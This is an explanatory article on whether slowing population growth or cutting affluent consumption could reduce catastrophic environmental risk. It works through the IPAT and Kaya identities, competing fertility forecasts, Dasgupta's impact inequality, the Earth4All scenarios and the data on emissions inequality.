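# Population growth and consumption per person as levers for reducing catastrophic environmental risk

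## How population, consumption and technology combine into environmental pressure

People put pressure on the environment by taking materials, land and water from it and by putting waste back into it, including carbon dioxide from burning fuel. This pressure grows with the number of people and with how much each of them consumes, and it falls as technology becomes cleaner. Some writers on global catastrophe have therefore proposed that governments could make a worldwide disaster less likely by slowing population growth or limiting consumption.

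A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or gravely harms a large part of humanity across several continents. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Proposals to reduce these risks usually treat population and consumption as risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely or more severe but are not catastrophes themselves. For example, a crowded country that has cleared its forests and pumped down its aquifers has fewer resources to draw on in a long drought.

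The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit that publishes surveys of global risks, has made this connection for years. In the summary of its 2015 report on twelve such risks, it described its work as covering climate change, other environmental damage and political violence, and how these are "linked to poverty and the rapid growth in global population". Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) paired population growth with patterns of consumption and production. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) had a chapter on "Global population size", between the chapters on ecological collapse and climate tipping points. Population size appears in none of that report's three classes of risk (human action, natural catastrophes and emerging risks), which is more consistent with treating it as a risk factor than as a risk.

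### The arithmetic

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so that each year's growth builds on all the growth before it. At a yearly rate $g$, a quantity that starts at $x_0$ reaches $x_0(1+g)^t$ after $t$ years, and it doubles in

$$t_{\text{double}} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage comes close enough: 1% a year gives a doubling in about 70 years, 2% in about 35.

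To see how population and consumption combine, take any environmental pressure $I$ (for "impact"), such as tonnes of ore mined in a year. Then multiply and divide it by the population $P$ and by economic output $Y$:

$$I = P \times \frac{Y}{P} \times \frac{I}{Y}$$

Everything on the right cancels except $I$, so the equation holds for any country, year and pressure. Economists and ecologists call the second term affluence ($A$), meaning output or consumption per person, and the third term technology ($T$), which gives the equation its name, IPAT. "Technology" is a slightly misleading label because the term is pressure per unit of output, or intensity, which falls both when a steelworks installs a better furnace and when people spend less of their money on steel and more on haircuts.

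If population grows by 1% a year and consumption per person by 2%, total consumption grows by just over 3% a year (1.01 × 1.02 = 1.0302). If intensity, the environmental pressure per unit of consumption, stays the same, pressure doubles in about 23 years. By then there are 26% more people, each consuming 59% more. To keep pressure level, intensity must fall by 2.9% a year. To halve pressure in 30 years while both kinds of growth continue, intensity must fall by a little over 5% a year.

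Decoupling is the separation of economic growth from environmental damage. In the example, output grows by 3% a year. If intensity falls by 2% a year, pressure still grows, but only by about 1% a year, which is relative decoupling. If intensity falls by 4% a year, pressure falls by about 1% a year, which is absolute decoupling. Whether the world can sustain absolute decoupling for decades is perhaps the most contested question in the debate.

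Around 1990 the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya split the technology term in two for the case of carbon dioxide. With $E$ for energy use and $C$ for emissions, the Kaya identity is

$$C = P \times \frac{Y}{P} \times \frac{E}{Y} \times \frac{C}{E}$$

Different measures reduce the last two terms. Insulation and efficient motors lower energy per unit of GDP, while wind turbines and nuclear plants lower emissions per unit of energy. For small changes, the yearly growth rates of the four terms add up to the growth rate of emissions, which makes the identity useful for interpreting historical data.

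Either identity can be applied to a territory or to a group of consumers. If a Chinese mill makes the beams for a German office block, the emissions from making them count toward China's total in a territorial account. In a footprint account, which assigns pressure to whoever consumes the finished goods, they count toward Germany's. The world total is the same in both accounts.

### The quarrel behind the equation

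IPAT came out of an argument about what was to blame for American pollution. On one side were Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who had written *The Population Bomb* (1968), and the physicist John Holdren. On the other was Barry Commoner, a biologist and anti-pollution campaigner who published *The Closing Circle* in 1971. Commoner pointed out that many kinds of pollution in the United States had grown several times over since 1946, while the population had grown by only about 42%. He blamed the technologies that industry had adopted after the war, such as detergents in place of soap and synthetic fibres in place of cotton.

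One of Commoner's examples was the throwaway beer bottle. Between 1950 and 1967, American use of non-returnable beer bottles rose by nearly 600%. Population rose by about 30% and beer drinking per person by about 5%, but the number of these bottles per gallon of beer rose by about 400%, because brewers had stopped taking bottles back. Commoner concluded that population was a minor cause and that the remedy was to change how industry made things.

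Ehrlich and Holdren had already made the opposite case in *Impact of Population Growth* (1971). They wrote impact as population times impact per person, and argued that impact per person itself rises with population because a larger population must farm poorer land and mine lower-grade ores. In 1972 they attacked Commoner's book in print, objecting partly that the factors multiply, so a modest rise in population enlarges the effect of a rise in any other factor. Commoner replied. By then both sides were using some version of the three-factor equation, but they still disagreed about what it implied.

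The beer bottles show how that could happen. Population grew by 30% while total bottle use grew by nearly 600%, and dividing the first figure by the second attributes about 5% of the increase to population. But Americans would have used 23% fewer bottles in 1967 if the population had stayed at its 1950 level. The usual modern method splits the growth in logarithms, because they turn multiplication into addition, and attributes about 14% to population. All three figures are correctly calculated from the same data, so a writer can choose one that makes population look trivial or important.

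### What drove past growth

Modern attempts to divide up the growth in global pressure face the same difficulty, though their broad findings are fairly stable. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, used the Kaya factors in its 2022 report on mitigation. It found that from 2010 to 2019, rising GDP per person raised carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels by 2.3% a year and population growth raised them by 1.2% a year. Falling energy use per unit of GDP reduced them by 2% a year and cleaner energy by another 0.3%, leaving net growth of 1.2% a year.

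On these numbers, population accounts for about a third of the upward push on emissions during the 2010s and affluence for two thirds, while efficiency cancelled most of their combined effect. Population's 1.2% is also the same size as the whole net increase, so one could correctly say that population growth was responsible for all of the rise in emissions. By the same reasoning, affluence was responsible for nearly twice the rise, so their shares of the upward push are a fairer summary.

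For materials, population growth and rising output per person appear to have contributed more evenly over a longer period. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* put world extraction of materials (biomass, fossil fuels, metals and minerals) at about 30 billion tonnes in 1970 and projected about 106 billion in 2024, roughly 3.5 times as much. Population and world output per person each rose roughly 2.2-fold over those years. Extraction would have grown nearly fivefold if materials used per unit of output had not fallen by about a quarter.

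Over half a century, population and affluence contributed about equally to the growth in materials use, while in the 2010s affluence contributed about twice as much as population to the growth in carbon emissions. Some of the difference between these results comes from comparing different pressures, but much of it comes from the choice of starting date, because population was growing about twice as fast around 1970 as it is now.

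### Why an identity cannot show causes

IPAT is true because its terms cancel, so no observation could contradict it. It would be equally true with pianos in place of output, since pressure equals population times pianos per person times pressure per piano. An analyst could then calculate the share of global warming "due to" growth in pianos per person. Output is a far better choice than pianos, but the reasons come from what people know about economies, not from the identity.

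Policymakers want to know how much lower emissions would have been if births had been lower. The identity can answer this only if the other factors would have stayed the same, and there are good reasons to doubt that they would. Couples with fewer children may earn and spend more per person. Rising incomes tend to go along with falling birth rates, so growth in one factor slows growth in another. Cheaper and cleaner technology can lead people to use more of it. Some economists argue that more people produce more inventions, which would lower intensity, while Ehrlich and Holdren argued that more people raise impact per head. Depending on which of these links are strong, slower population growth could have a larger or smaller effect than a decomposition suggests.

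In the 1990s the sociologists Thomas Dietz and Eugene Rosa tried to make the relationship testable. They replaced the identity with a statistical model,

$$I = a\,P^{b} A^{c} T^{d} e$$

where $e$ is an error term and the exponents come from data. IPAT assumes that each exponent is exactly one. For carbon dioxide they found a population exponent slightly above one, so that a country with 10% more people emitted a little more than 10% extra, other things equal. That is useful evidence that population's effect is roughly proportional. It comes from comparing different countries at one time, however, and large countries differ from small ones in more than size. It does not settle what happens in a single country when its birth rate falls.

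Global averages also distort the role of population. Imagine two countries with a billion people each, one emitting 10 tonnes per person and the other 1 tonne, for a total of 11 billion tonnes. If the poorer country grows by half, world population rises by 25% and emissions rise by less than 5%. Applying IPAT to the world total would show 25% growth from population, largely offset by a fall in emissions per person, even though nobody in either country had changed how they lived. Real population growth is uneven in a similar way. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* lists Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Niger and Somalia among nine countries and areas whose populations are likely to double between 2024 and 2054. Emissions per person in these countries are far below the world average. A decomposition that works country by country and adds up the results therefore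 attributes less emissions growth to population than one that starts from world totals.

### Which of the factors is still growing exponentially

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, a pace that would double the population every 35 years. The fear that this would continue shaped the dispute of the early 1970s. The growth rate has since roughly halved and is still falling. The population took 48 years to double from four billion in 1974 to eight billion in 2022, and no mainstream projection shows it doubling again. Consumption per person has kept growing at around 2% a year with no clear sign of slowing, so "exponential growth" now describes consumption better than it describes population.

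Population growth has slowed because women are having fewer children. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at the current birth rates for each age. According to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), the world's rate was 5 in 1950. The United Nations puts it at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. Replacement fertility, the rate that keeps a population's size constant in the long run, is about 2.1 in rich countries. It is slightly above two because some girls die before they can have children and slightly more boys than girls are born. More than half of all countries are already below replacement.

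When fertility falls, population growth slows only after a delay, an effect demographers call population momentum. Suppose the women of a country have long had four surviving children each, and from tomorrow they have two. The children already born outnumber their parents by two to one. As the daughters grow up and have two children each, births stay well above deaths, because the people dying of old age come from much smaller generations. The population stops growing only several decades later, when the large generations grow old.

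The United Nations estimated the effect of momentum by comparing its main projection with one in which fertility moves at once to replacement everywhere and death rates stay constant. Momentum accounts for 79% of the population growth it expects up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, and longer lives account for another 19%. Fertility above replacement accounts for almost none of the global growth, because low birth rates in some regions offset high ones in others. Momentum can also reduce populations. In countries whose populations have already peaked, the number of women of childbearing age will fall by a third by 2054, and these populations would keep shrinking for decades even if fertility quickly returned to replacement.

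### Two views of the peak

How much more the world's population will grow is less certain than it was a few years ago. In the United Nations' 2024 projection, its most recent, the population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then declines slowly. The UN puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% ten years earlier.

In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility has probably already dropped below replacement. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, some 1.3 billion lower and nearly thirty years sooner than the United Nations expects.

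*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026) reports that the United Nations puts world fertility at about 2.23 in 2026, while the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it only slightly lower, at 2.19 or less. The economists adjusted the official figures for recent birth counts in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines, which were lower than projected, and they suspect that births in parts of Africa are overstated too. They also use a higher replacement rate for the world, about 2.2, because more children die young in poor countries and some countries have unusually many male births. Even the United Nations' own projection would fall below that rate within about a decade. The exact date of the crossing is therefore not worth much argument, and the two economists caution against fixing it to one year. In an earlier interview with Thompson,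 in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Fernández-Villaverde had placed it in 2023.

The forecasts differ by over a billion people because they project different paths for fertility from here, not because of the gap of 0.04 children per woman in their starting rates. The United Nations expects the world rate to fall to 2.1 by the late 2040s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see much faster declines, concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found downward national trends in 219 of them, none of which was levelling off. Thailand's rate was about 0.87 in 2025 and Colombia's 1.01, lower than in most rich countries. Even if fertility were exactly at replacement everywhere and people did not live longer, population momentum would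 carry the world to about 9.6 billion by 2054. Their forecast peak of 9 billion therefore requires fertility well below replacement across much of the world for the next three decades.

The United Nations assumes that fertility will recover slightly in countries where women have fewer than two children on average, based on 39 countries where it fell below two and then rose over at least two successive five-year periods. Fernández-Villaverde has said that this "does not make a lot of sense" (quoted in AEI's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*), and recent data mostly support him. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examined 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 children per woman by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those 40 it has since dropped back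 below 1.5.

Much of the earlier recovery in fertility came from timing. When women put off having children, the yearly rate falls, and it rises again once the postponement slows, even if women end up with no more children than before. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, therefore separate yearly rates from cohort rates, the average number of children that women born in a given period have over their lives. Low cohort rates have not rebounded. According to the passages of their conclusion that Sawyer (2026) reposted, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small recovery from timing and little more, with rates near 1 child per woman in East Asia, about 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe.

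Still, the rebound probably explains less of the gap than the attention it gets suggests. In the countries whose populations have already peaked, which hold 28% of the world's people, the United Nations assumes that fertility will be only a quarter of a child per woman higher in 2100 than in 2023, with little of that increase coming before 2056. Most of the missing billion must come from countries where fertility was at or above replacement until recently, or still is. The United Nations projects a gentle decline in those countries, while the two economists project a steep one.

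Other forecasts fall between the two or close to the lower one. A study in *The Lancet* put the peak at 9.7 billion in 2064 (Cohen, 2020). Earth4All researchers working for the Global Challenges Foundation projected a peak just below 9 billion around 2050, or 8.5 billion if the world invested much more in economic development, education and health. The United Nations' previous projections had a slightly higher and later peak than its current ones (Our World in Data, 2024).

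| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2022 edition | 10.4 billion | 2086 |
| United Nations, 2024 edition, main scenario | 10.3 billion | 2084 |
| *The Lancet* study of 2020 | 9.7 billion | 2064 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion | about 2056 |
| United Nations, 2024 edition, low scenario | 8.95 billion | 2053 |
| Earth4All | just below 9 billion | about 2050 |

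Recent errors in the United Nations' population figures have mostly been overestimates. Aris reports that 37 countries with fresh data had 9.3% fewer births than the United Nations had projected. The United Nations' forecast for 2100 is also about 700 million lower than the one it made a decade earlier. A population peak well before the 2080s therefore looks likely. A peak in the 2050s is less certain because it depends heavily on sub-Saharan Africa, where much of the remaining growth will happen and statistics are weakest. Fertility has fallen faster than the United Nations expected in Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda, but more slowly than expected in Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

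The choice of population forecast affects the IPAT arithmetic, but less than the headlines imply. The United Nations' figures work out to population growth of about 0.65% a year from 2024 to 2054, and those of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick to about 0.3%. If consumption per person keeps growing by 2% a year, intensity (environmental pressure per unit of consumption) would have to fall by about 2.6% a year in the first case and 2.2% in the second just to keep total pressure level. By 2056 the population would be a little over a fifth larger than in 2024 in the first case and about a tenth larger in the second, but in both cases average consumption per person would be nearly 90% higher. The United Nations' demographers wrote in a footnote that a sustainable future "hinges more on human behaviours than on human numbers".

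## The case for slowing population growth

Few writers who want to slow population growth for environmental reasons think population is the whole problem. In *Impact of Population Growth*, Ehrlich and Holdren (1971) called population control "necessary but not alone sufficient" and warned that the people already alive could destroy civilization even if growth stopped. They also considered population growth most serious in rich countries, because each person born there would consume much more. More recent writers focus mainly on sub-Saharan Africa, where birth rates are highest.

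### Why damage could grow faster than population

Ehrlich and Holdren's main claim was that $F$, the impact per person, itself depends on the size of the population:

$$I = P \times F(P)$$

A larger population can share power stations and sewage works, which lowers environmental impact per person, $F$. It also uses up the best resources first, which raises $F$. Ehrlich and Holdren judged that the United States had already gained most of the benefits of sharing. They expected that supplying each person would take more energy from then on, as the country turned to poorer land and ores, used more fertiliser and brought water from more distant rivers.

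They used sewage as an example. If a lake can absorb only a fixed amount of waste and the population around it doubles, each person's discharge must halve. Each further step of cleaning costs more than the last. Standard treatment in a large plant cost about 8 cents per thousand gallons at the time, while making the water fit to drink cost 34 cents. If halving the discharge doubles the cost per person, doubling the population quadruples the total cost.

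Damage can also come suddenly. In another of their examples, 500 people can pour raw sewage into a lake without changing it much, but 505 overload it. This part of the argument bears most directly on catastrophe, since a small addition to the population could have a very large effect if the world were near such a threshold.

The evidence that damage grows faster than population is fairly weak for carbon dioxide, since Dietz and Rosa's exponent was only slightly above one. Ehrlich and Holdren expected most of the "easy" ways of reducing impact per person to run out within twenty years, yet energy use per unit of GDP was still falling by 2% a year in the 2010s. Their point about timing has held up better. Critics had said population policy deserved a low priority because it would take effect more slowly than anything else, and Ehrlich and Holdren replied that this was a reason to start at once.

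### The impact inequality

The best-known modern version of the argument comes from the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, whom the British finance minister asked in 2019 to review the economics of biodiversity. *The Dasgupta Review* appeared in 2021. It turns on a comparison between what people take from the biosphere (the living part of the Earth) and what the biosphere can replace:

$$\frac{N y}{\alpha} > G(S)$$

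Here $N$ is world population and $y$ is output per person, so $Ny$ is world GDP. The symbol $\alpha$ is the efficiency with which people turn nature's goods and services into GDP. Its inverse is intensity, the T in IPAT, so the left-hand side is IPAT again. On the right, $S$ is the stock of living nature and $G(S)$ is how much of it regenerates in a year.

When demand exceeds regeneration, $G$, the stock shrinks. A depleted forest or fishery usually grows back more slowly than a healthy one, so $G$ falls too and the gap widens even if demand stays level. Dasgupta calls the excess of demand over regeneration the impact inequality. To estimate its size, he relies on the Global Footprint Network, a research group that adds up the land and sea needed to supply what people use and to absorb their carbon dioxide. The group estimates that demand is about 1.7 times what the biosphere can sustain.

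Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Barrett (2021), in *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals*, asked how fast efficiency would have to improve to close the gap by 2030. Writing $g$ for a yearly growth rate and $R$ for the ratio of demand to regeneration, they used

$$g(\alpha) = g(Ny) - g(R) - g(G)$$

World GDP had been growing by 3.4% a year and the ratio by 1.1%, while regeneration had been falling by 1.2%. Together, these rates imply that efficiency had been improving by 3.5% a year. To fall from 1.7 to 1 in ten years, the ratio would have to drop by 5.4% a year. If GDP and regeneration kept to their trends, efficiency would have to improve by 3.4 + 5.4 + 1.2 = 10% a year. Even with no economic growth and almost no further loss of nature, it would have to improve by 5.5% a year. They concluded that efficiency alone was very unlikely to close the gap.

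On Dasgupta's figures, lower consumption in rich countries would not be enough to bring humanity's demand on the biosphere down to what the biosphere can sustainably supply. In *How Many People Can Earth Support in Comfort?*, Dasgupta (2024) considered halving average income in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries with 1.5 billion people, from $40,000 to $20,000. World output would fall by a quarter, and the ratio of demand to sustainable supply would fall from the 1.6 he used there to 1.2. This assumes that a person's footprint is proportional to income. When Dasgupta and colleagues compared 136 countries, they found that footprint rises much more slowly, roughly with income to the power 0.41. At that rate, doubling a country's income raises its footprint by only a third, while doubling its population doubles it. This supports the emphasis on population, at least as far as differences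 between countries can predict what happens within one.

The argument relies heavily on the estimate that humanity demands 1.7 times what the biosphere can supply, but that overshoot comes mostly from carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide makes up about 60% of humanity's footprint in the Global Footprint Network's own accounts. Without it, demand would be around 0.7 times what the biosphere can supply, so clean energy could remove the measured overshoot without any change in population. Defenders reply that the footprint leaves out damage such as soil erosion and species loss, so the true gap may be larger. The figure for falling regeneration is even less reliable, because Dasgupta and colleagues took it from an estimate of natural capital that includes minerals, which do not regenerate.

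### How many people the Earth could support

Dasgupta and his daughter Aisha, a demographer, first estimated a sustainable world population in 2017, in *Socially Embedded Preferences, Environmental Externalities, and Reproductive Rights*. The version in the Review and in the 2021 paper starts from a simple model of world output $Q$:

$$Q = K^{1-\rho}\,(\varphi N)^{\rho}$$

$K$ combines produced capital, such as machines and buildings, with natural capital. The share of people who work is $\varphi$, and $\rho$, set at 0.5, measures how strongly output responds to the number of workers. They calculate $K$ from 2019 world output of about $120 trillion and a population of 7.8 billion. To bring the economy back within nature's limits, they divide $K$ by 1.5, a deliberately cautious figure for the overshoot. They then choose a comfortable income of $20,000 per person, a little above the 2019 average,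 and solve for the population that could earn it.

Their estimate is 3.3 billion people, about the world's population in the early 1960s. A population of 9 billion could sustain an average income of only about $11,800, roughly a quarter below the 2019 level.

With $\rho$ at 0.5 the model reduces to a short formula, where $y_{2019}$ is the 2019 average income and $y^*$ the target:

$$N^* = \frac{N_{2019}}{1.5}\left(\frac{y_{2019}}{y^*}\right)^{2}$$

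The share of people who work cancels out, so it doesn't matter that the Dasguptas put it at 38% when about 65% of the world's people are of working age. Their inputs give about 3.1 billion, slightly less than their published figure. The formula also shows why the number is so low. At the 2019 income, the sustainable population would be 7.8 ÷ 1.5 = 5.2 billion. Raising the income target by 30% removes another 2 billion, because the model includes no new machines, buildings or technology, so output per person can rise only if the workforce shrinks. Even with no ecological overshoot, the model would give a sustainable population of only 4.6 billion at an income of $20,000.

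Much of the result therefore comes from holding the economy fixed, and the estimate is a poor guide to how many people could live well with cleaner technology. Dasgupta and colleagues describe their calculations as "crude, back-of-the-envelope exercises", and the Review treats 3.3 billion mainly as a sign of how fast humanity has overstrained nature. It also argues that better technology will not come by itself, because inventors have little reason to economise on nature while it is free to use, or even subsidised.

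### Why couples might have more children than suits everyone

Even if a smaller population would be better for everyone, the case for government action on births depends on whether parents already take the costs of having children into account. The Dasguptas argue that parents bear only some of these costs. The rest are externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who made the decision. Parents pay for a child's food and schooling, but the child's lifetime demands on the atmosphere, fisheries and forests fall almost entirely on others. Where anyone can use such resources for free, each couple may reasonably decide to have a child, even though the combined environmental cost of everyone's children leaves them all worse off.

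Barrett, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Social dimensions of fertility behavior and consumption patterns in the Anthropocene*, described a second externality, from imitation. In their model, couples want more children when their neighbours have more. For example, couples might want two children where everyone has two, and six where everyone has six, with a tipping point at four. If the average is between four and six, couples want more children than the average, and it rises to six. If it is below four, they want fewer than the average, and it falls to two. A society can therefore stay at six even if every couple would prefer that everyone had two.

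Evidence that social norms influence fertility comes from several countries. In parts of rural Kenya with close social networks and little market trade, women were likely to use contraception if many in their network did, and unlikely to if few did. In India, fertility fell state by state as cable television arrived. Both patterns could have other causes. Women in the same network may, for example, use the same clinic. A study in Bangladesh handles this problem better by comparing women of different religions in the same community. It found that a woman's use of contraception followed that of her own religious group and not that of the other. A shared clinic could not explain this, though religious teaching might explain some of it.

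If imitation matters this much, fertility could fall a long way without coercion or taxes, because people would only need to expect others to have smaller families. Broadcasting and community discussions could spread that expectation. Family planning surveys would also be asking the wrong question, because they ask a woman how many children she wants but not how many she would want if her neighbours had fewer. The Dasguptas' 2017 paper concluded that basing family planning entirely on individual reproductive rights has weaknesses, because meeting people's existing wishes does not change the norm that shapes them. This makes many advocates of reproductive rights uneasy, since governments have in the past used collective goals to justify coercion.

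### Measures worth taking anyway

Other supporters avoid this conflict by proposing only measures that they think would be worth the money even if the environmental benefit were small. For example, Bongaarts and O'Neill (2018), in *Global warming policy*, criticised the IPCC for saying almost nothing about population policy, and recommended voluntary family planning and better education for women and girls. These measures improve health and help women have the number of children they want. They also slow emissions and make poor countries better able to cope with a warmer climate.

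Bongaarts, a demographer, and O'Neill, who models population and climate, described four beliefs that they thought had kept population growth off the agenda: that it is no longer a problem, that population policies do not work, that population matters little for the climate, and that the subject is too controversial. According to *A Review of "Global warming policy"* by Population Media Center, an American group that campaigns for smaller families, they pointed to 85 million unintended pregnancies and 32 million unplanned births a year, and estimated that slower population growth could eventually cut emissions by 40% or more. Unplanned births were nearly a quarter of all births, but helping women avoid them would reduce the total by less than that, because many came earlier than the women wanted, and preventing them would often only delay a birth.

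In 2022 the philosopher Philip Cafaro and the researchers Pernilla Hansson and Frank Götmark made a similar case for wildlife. They argued that overpopulation is a major cause of species loss, which many conservationists dispute, and that better access to contraception would help both people and other species. They also wanted conservationists to promote small families openly. This goes further than helping women have the number of children they already want, and the difference is large where women want four or five. The "no conflict" argument is strongest for the 53 million women in sub-Saharan Africa who, by Barrett and colleagues' figures, wanted to stop or delay childbearing but used no modern contraception. It gives less support to persuading couples who want large families to have fewer children.

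### The Earth4All scenarios

The Global Challenges Foundation asked Earth4All, an international team of economists and modellers, how many people the planet could support and, if that was fewer than are alive now, how to reach that number. *People and Planet* (Callegari and Stoknes, 2023) presents two scenarios in response. In "Too Little Too Late", the trends of 1980 to 2020 continue. In "Giant Leap", governments make very large efforts to end poverty, reduce inequality, empower women, and change how the world produces food and energy. They pay for this largely by taxing the rich.

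| | Too Little Too Late | Giant Leap |
|---|---|---|
| Peak population | 8.8 billion | 8.5 billion |
| Population in 2100 | 7.3 billion | about 6 billion |
| Income per person in 2100 | $42,000 | about $51,000 |
| Warming by 2100 | about 2.5°C | below 2°C |

Callegari and Stoknes give inconsistent dates for both peaks. They put the first in both 2046 and the 2050s, and the second in both 2040 and the 2050s.

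The model makes the birth rate in each of ten world regions depend only on GDP per person, using data from 1980 to 2018. Income stands in for education, contraception and social mobility, so schooling and contraception have no separate effect on births. Births fall steeply as poor regions grow richer, and more slowly once income passes about $15,000 per person. Without a minimum birth rate, births would fall almost to zero and humans would go extinct in the model before 2300, so the modellers added a minimum based on present data.

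This makes the model a weak guide to what schooling or health care would achieve. The model assumes that the historical link between income and births is causal and will keep the same shape. The very low fertility of Colombia and Thailand suggests that births now depend on much more than income. Even if the model is right, slower population growth explains little of the environmental improvement. Giant Leap has 18% fewer people than the other scenario in 2100, but income per person is 21% higher, so total output is about the same. The lower warming must come from cleaner energy and farming.

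Callegari and Stoknes concluded that humanity's main problem is "distribution rather than population". They estimated that if everyone received an equal share, the world could give 12.5 billion people a minimum standard of living by 2080 on current trends, and 14.5 billion by 2070 with a Giant Leap. The minimum included an income of $15,000 and 400 kg of crops a year. These totals are about four times the Dasguptas' because Callegari and Stoknes allowed technology to improve and did not require the economy to stay within nature's limits, which the current-trends scenario keeps exceeding. Their figures therefore don't show how long the world could provide for that many people.

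### What the view depends on

In *On Natural Capital* (January 2026), Dasgupta restated his version of the case. He kept the ratio of 1.7, named health and education policy as the means of influencing population, and argued that efficiency cannot improve forever because the economy is part of nature. To those who want growth only for another century, he replied that the overshoot already exists and that closing it is the most urgent task. That urgency is hard to reconcile with relying on lower birth rates, which would do little to close the gap in the next few decades because of population momentum.

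The impact inequality alone therefore does not establish that slowing population growth would help prevent catastrophe. The overshoot must threaten a disaster, rather than only a slow loss of income and species, and none of these works gives a probability for that. Cleaner technology must be too slow to remove the danger first. Smaller families must not offset the environmental gain by consuming more per person, and the loss of future workers and inventors must not outweigh it. Finally, policy must lower births faster than they are already falling. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right about an early peak, much of the change that Ehrlich and Holdren wanted is already happening, and new programmes can achieve less.

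## The case for cutting consumption by the affluent

Some environmental researchers accept the IPAT arithmetic but mainly emphasize affluence. They point out that the heaviest consumers live mostly in countries where birth rates are already low, so smaller families would do little to change what those people consume. Wiedmann, Lenzen and colleagues (2020) set out this view at length in *Scientists' warning on affluence*. They reviewed footprint studies and found that consumption was "by far the strongest determinant" of impact, while age, education, household size and type of housing mattered far less.

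Population could hardly have ranked first in that comparison, because the studies measured differences between households, not the effect of having more households. To assess the effect of population, Wiedmann and colleagues relied on studies that divided the growth in world totals among its causes. Those studies also found that consumption per person contributed more than population.

Proponents of these cuts use "affluent" for both the whole population of rich regions such as the European Union and the "super-affluent", roughly the richest 1% to 10% within each country. The distinction matters because limiting private jets is a very different proposal from limiting ordinary European living standards.

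### Why consumption keeps rising

Cleaner technology slows the growth of environmental damage, but for several decades consumption has mostly grown faster than technology could offset. Wiedmann and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that technology alone could reverse this in time, though supporters of green growth disagree. Wiedmann's team noted that wind turbines, power lines and electric cars also need metal, concrete and land. Spending on travel also rises faster than income, so people tend to start using cars and planes as they escape poverty.

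Competition for status adds to demand. A large house shows rank only if other people's houses are smaller. If everyone's house grows by a fifth, nobody gains rank, but the houses take more concrete to build and more energy to heat. Wiedmann and colleagues cite research in which people's happiness rose with their own income and fell with the income of their peers. If that is right, a cut that everyone shares would reduce happiness less than each person expects.

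The link from inequality to pollution is less clear. *Veblen effects and broken windows in an environmental OLG model* (2025), a study of status consumption, finds that rich countries where the top 10% own a larger share of the wealth tend to emit more per person, but that this relationship disappears among countries with good environmental records.

Some purchases begin as conveniences and become necessities. Once most people own cars, shops and jobs move to places that only drivers can easily reach, and the remaining households must buy cars as well. Smartphones have followed a similar path.

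Firms and governments have their own reasons to want growth. A firm that does not reinvest in cheaper production or new products risks losing its market to one that does, and a firm that reinvests needs to sell what its new machines can make. Governments want growth mainly to protect jobs. If output per hour of work rises by 1.5% a year while total output stays level for 20 years, the economy ends up needing 26% fewer hours of work. Either about a quarter of workers lose their jobs, or a 40-hour week shrinks to about 30 hours. Unemployment cuts tax revenue and raises welfare spending, so governments usually choose growth.

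Economists disagree about whether market economies must grow, as Wiedmann and colleagues acknowledge. Japan's economy has grown by less than 1% a year on average since the early 1990s without mass unemployment. But advocates of cutting consumption discuss reductions far larger than anything Japan has gone through. According to estimates that Wiedmann and colleagues cite, rich countries need to cut energy and resource use by 40% to 90%, with a fall in GDP of similar size.

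Wiedmann and colleagues' preferred order of action is to avoid, then shift, then improve. A household might give up a flight, take the train for the trips it still makes, and replace its oil heating with a heat pump. Supporters of green growth concentrate on improvements such as the heat pump. Wiedmann and colleagues also want a minimum and a maximum level of consumption. Some people who hold such views expect taxes, emissions caps and shorter working hours to be enough within a market economy. Others, including many advocates of degrowth (a planned reduction in the use of energy and materials), expect that capitalism would have to end.

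### Who causes the emissions

The 1% of people with the largest carbon footprints cause 15% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions from consumption, the top 10% cause 47%, and the bottom half cause 10%, according to *Climate Inequality Report 2025* (Chancel, Mohren and colleagues, 2025). Ranking people by income or wealth gives a similar pattern. The top 10% is about 800 million people, so it includes many households in rich countries that think of themselves as ordinary.

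These shares account for a large part of recent warming. In *High-income groups disproportionately contribute to climate extremes worldwide*, Schöngart, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) used a simple climate model to estimate that about 0.40°C of the 0.61°C of warming between 1990 and 2020 would not have occurred without the emissions of the richest 10% since 1990. The world would have warmed by 2.9°C over the same period if everyone had emitted like the richest 10%, and hardly at all if everyone had emitted like the poorest half. Schöngart and colleagues stress that they measured contributions and did not assign responsibility.

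All such figures depend on how researchers assign the emissions of firms to people. Chancel and Rehm (2023), in *Accounting for the carbon footprint of capital ownership*, compared three methods. For a cement works, the consumption method assigns emissions to the people who buy things made with cement, while the ownership method assigns them to the people who own the works. The mixed method follows the consumption method except for investment, so if a carmaker uses the cement to build a factory, the emissions go to the carmaker's owners. In the United States, the richest 10% account for 24% of emissions under the consumption method, 32% under the mixed method and 50% under the ownership method.

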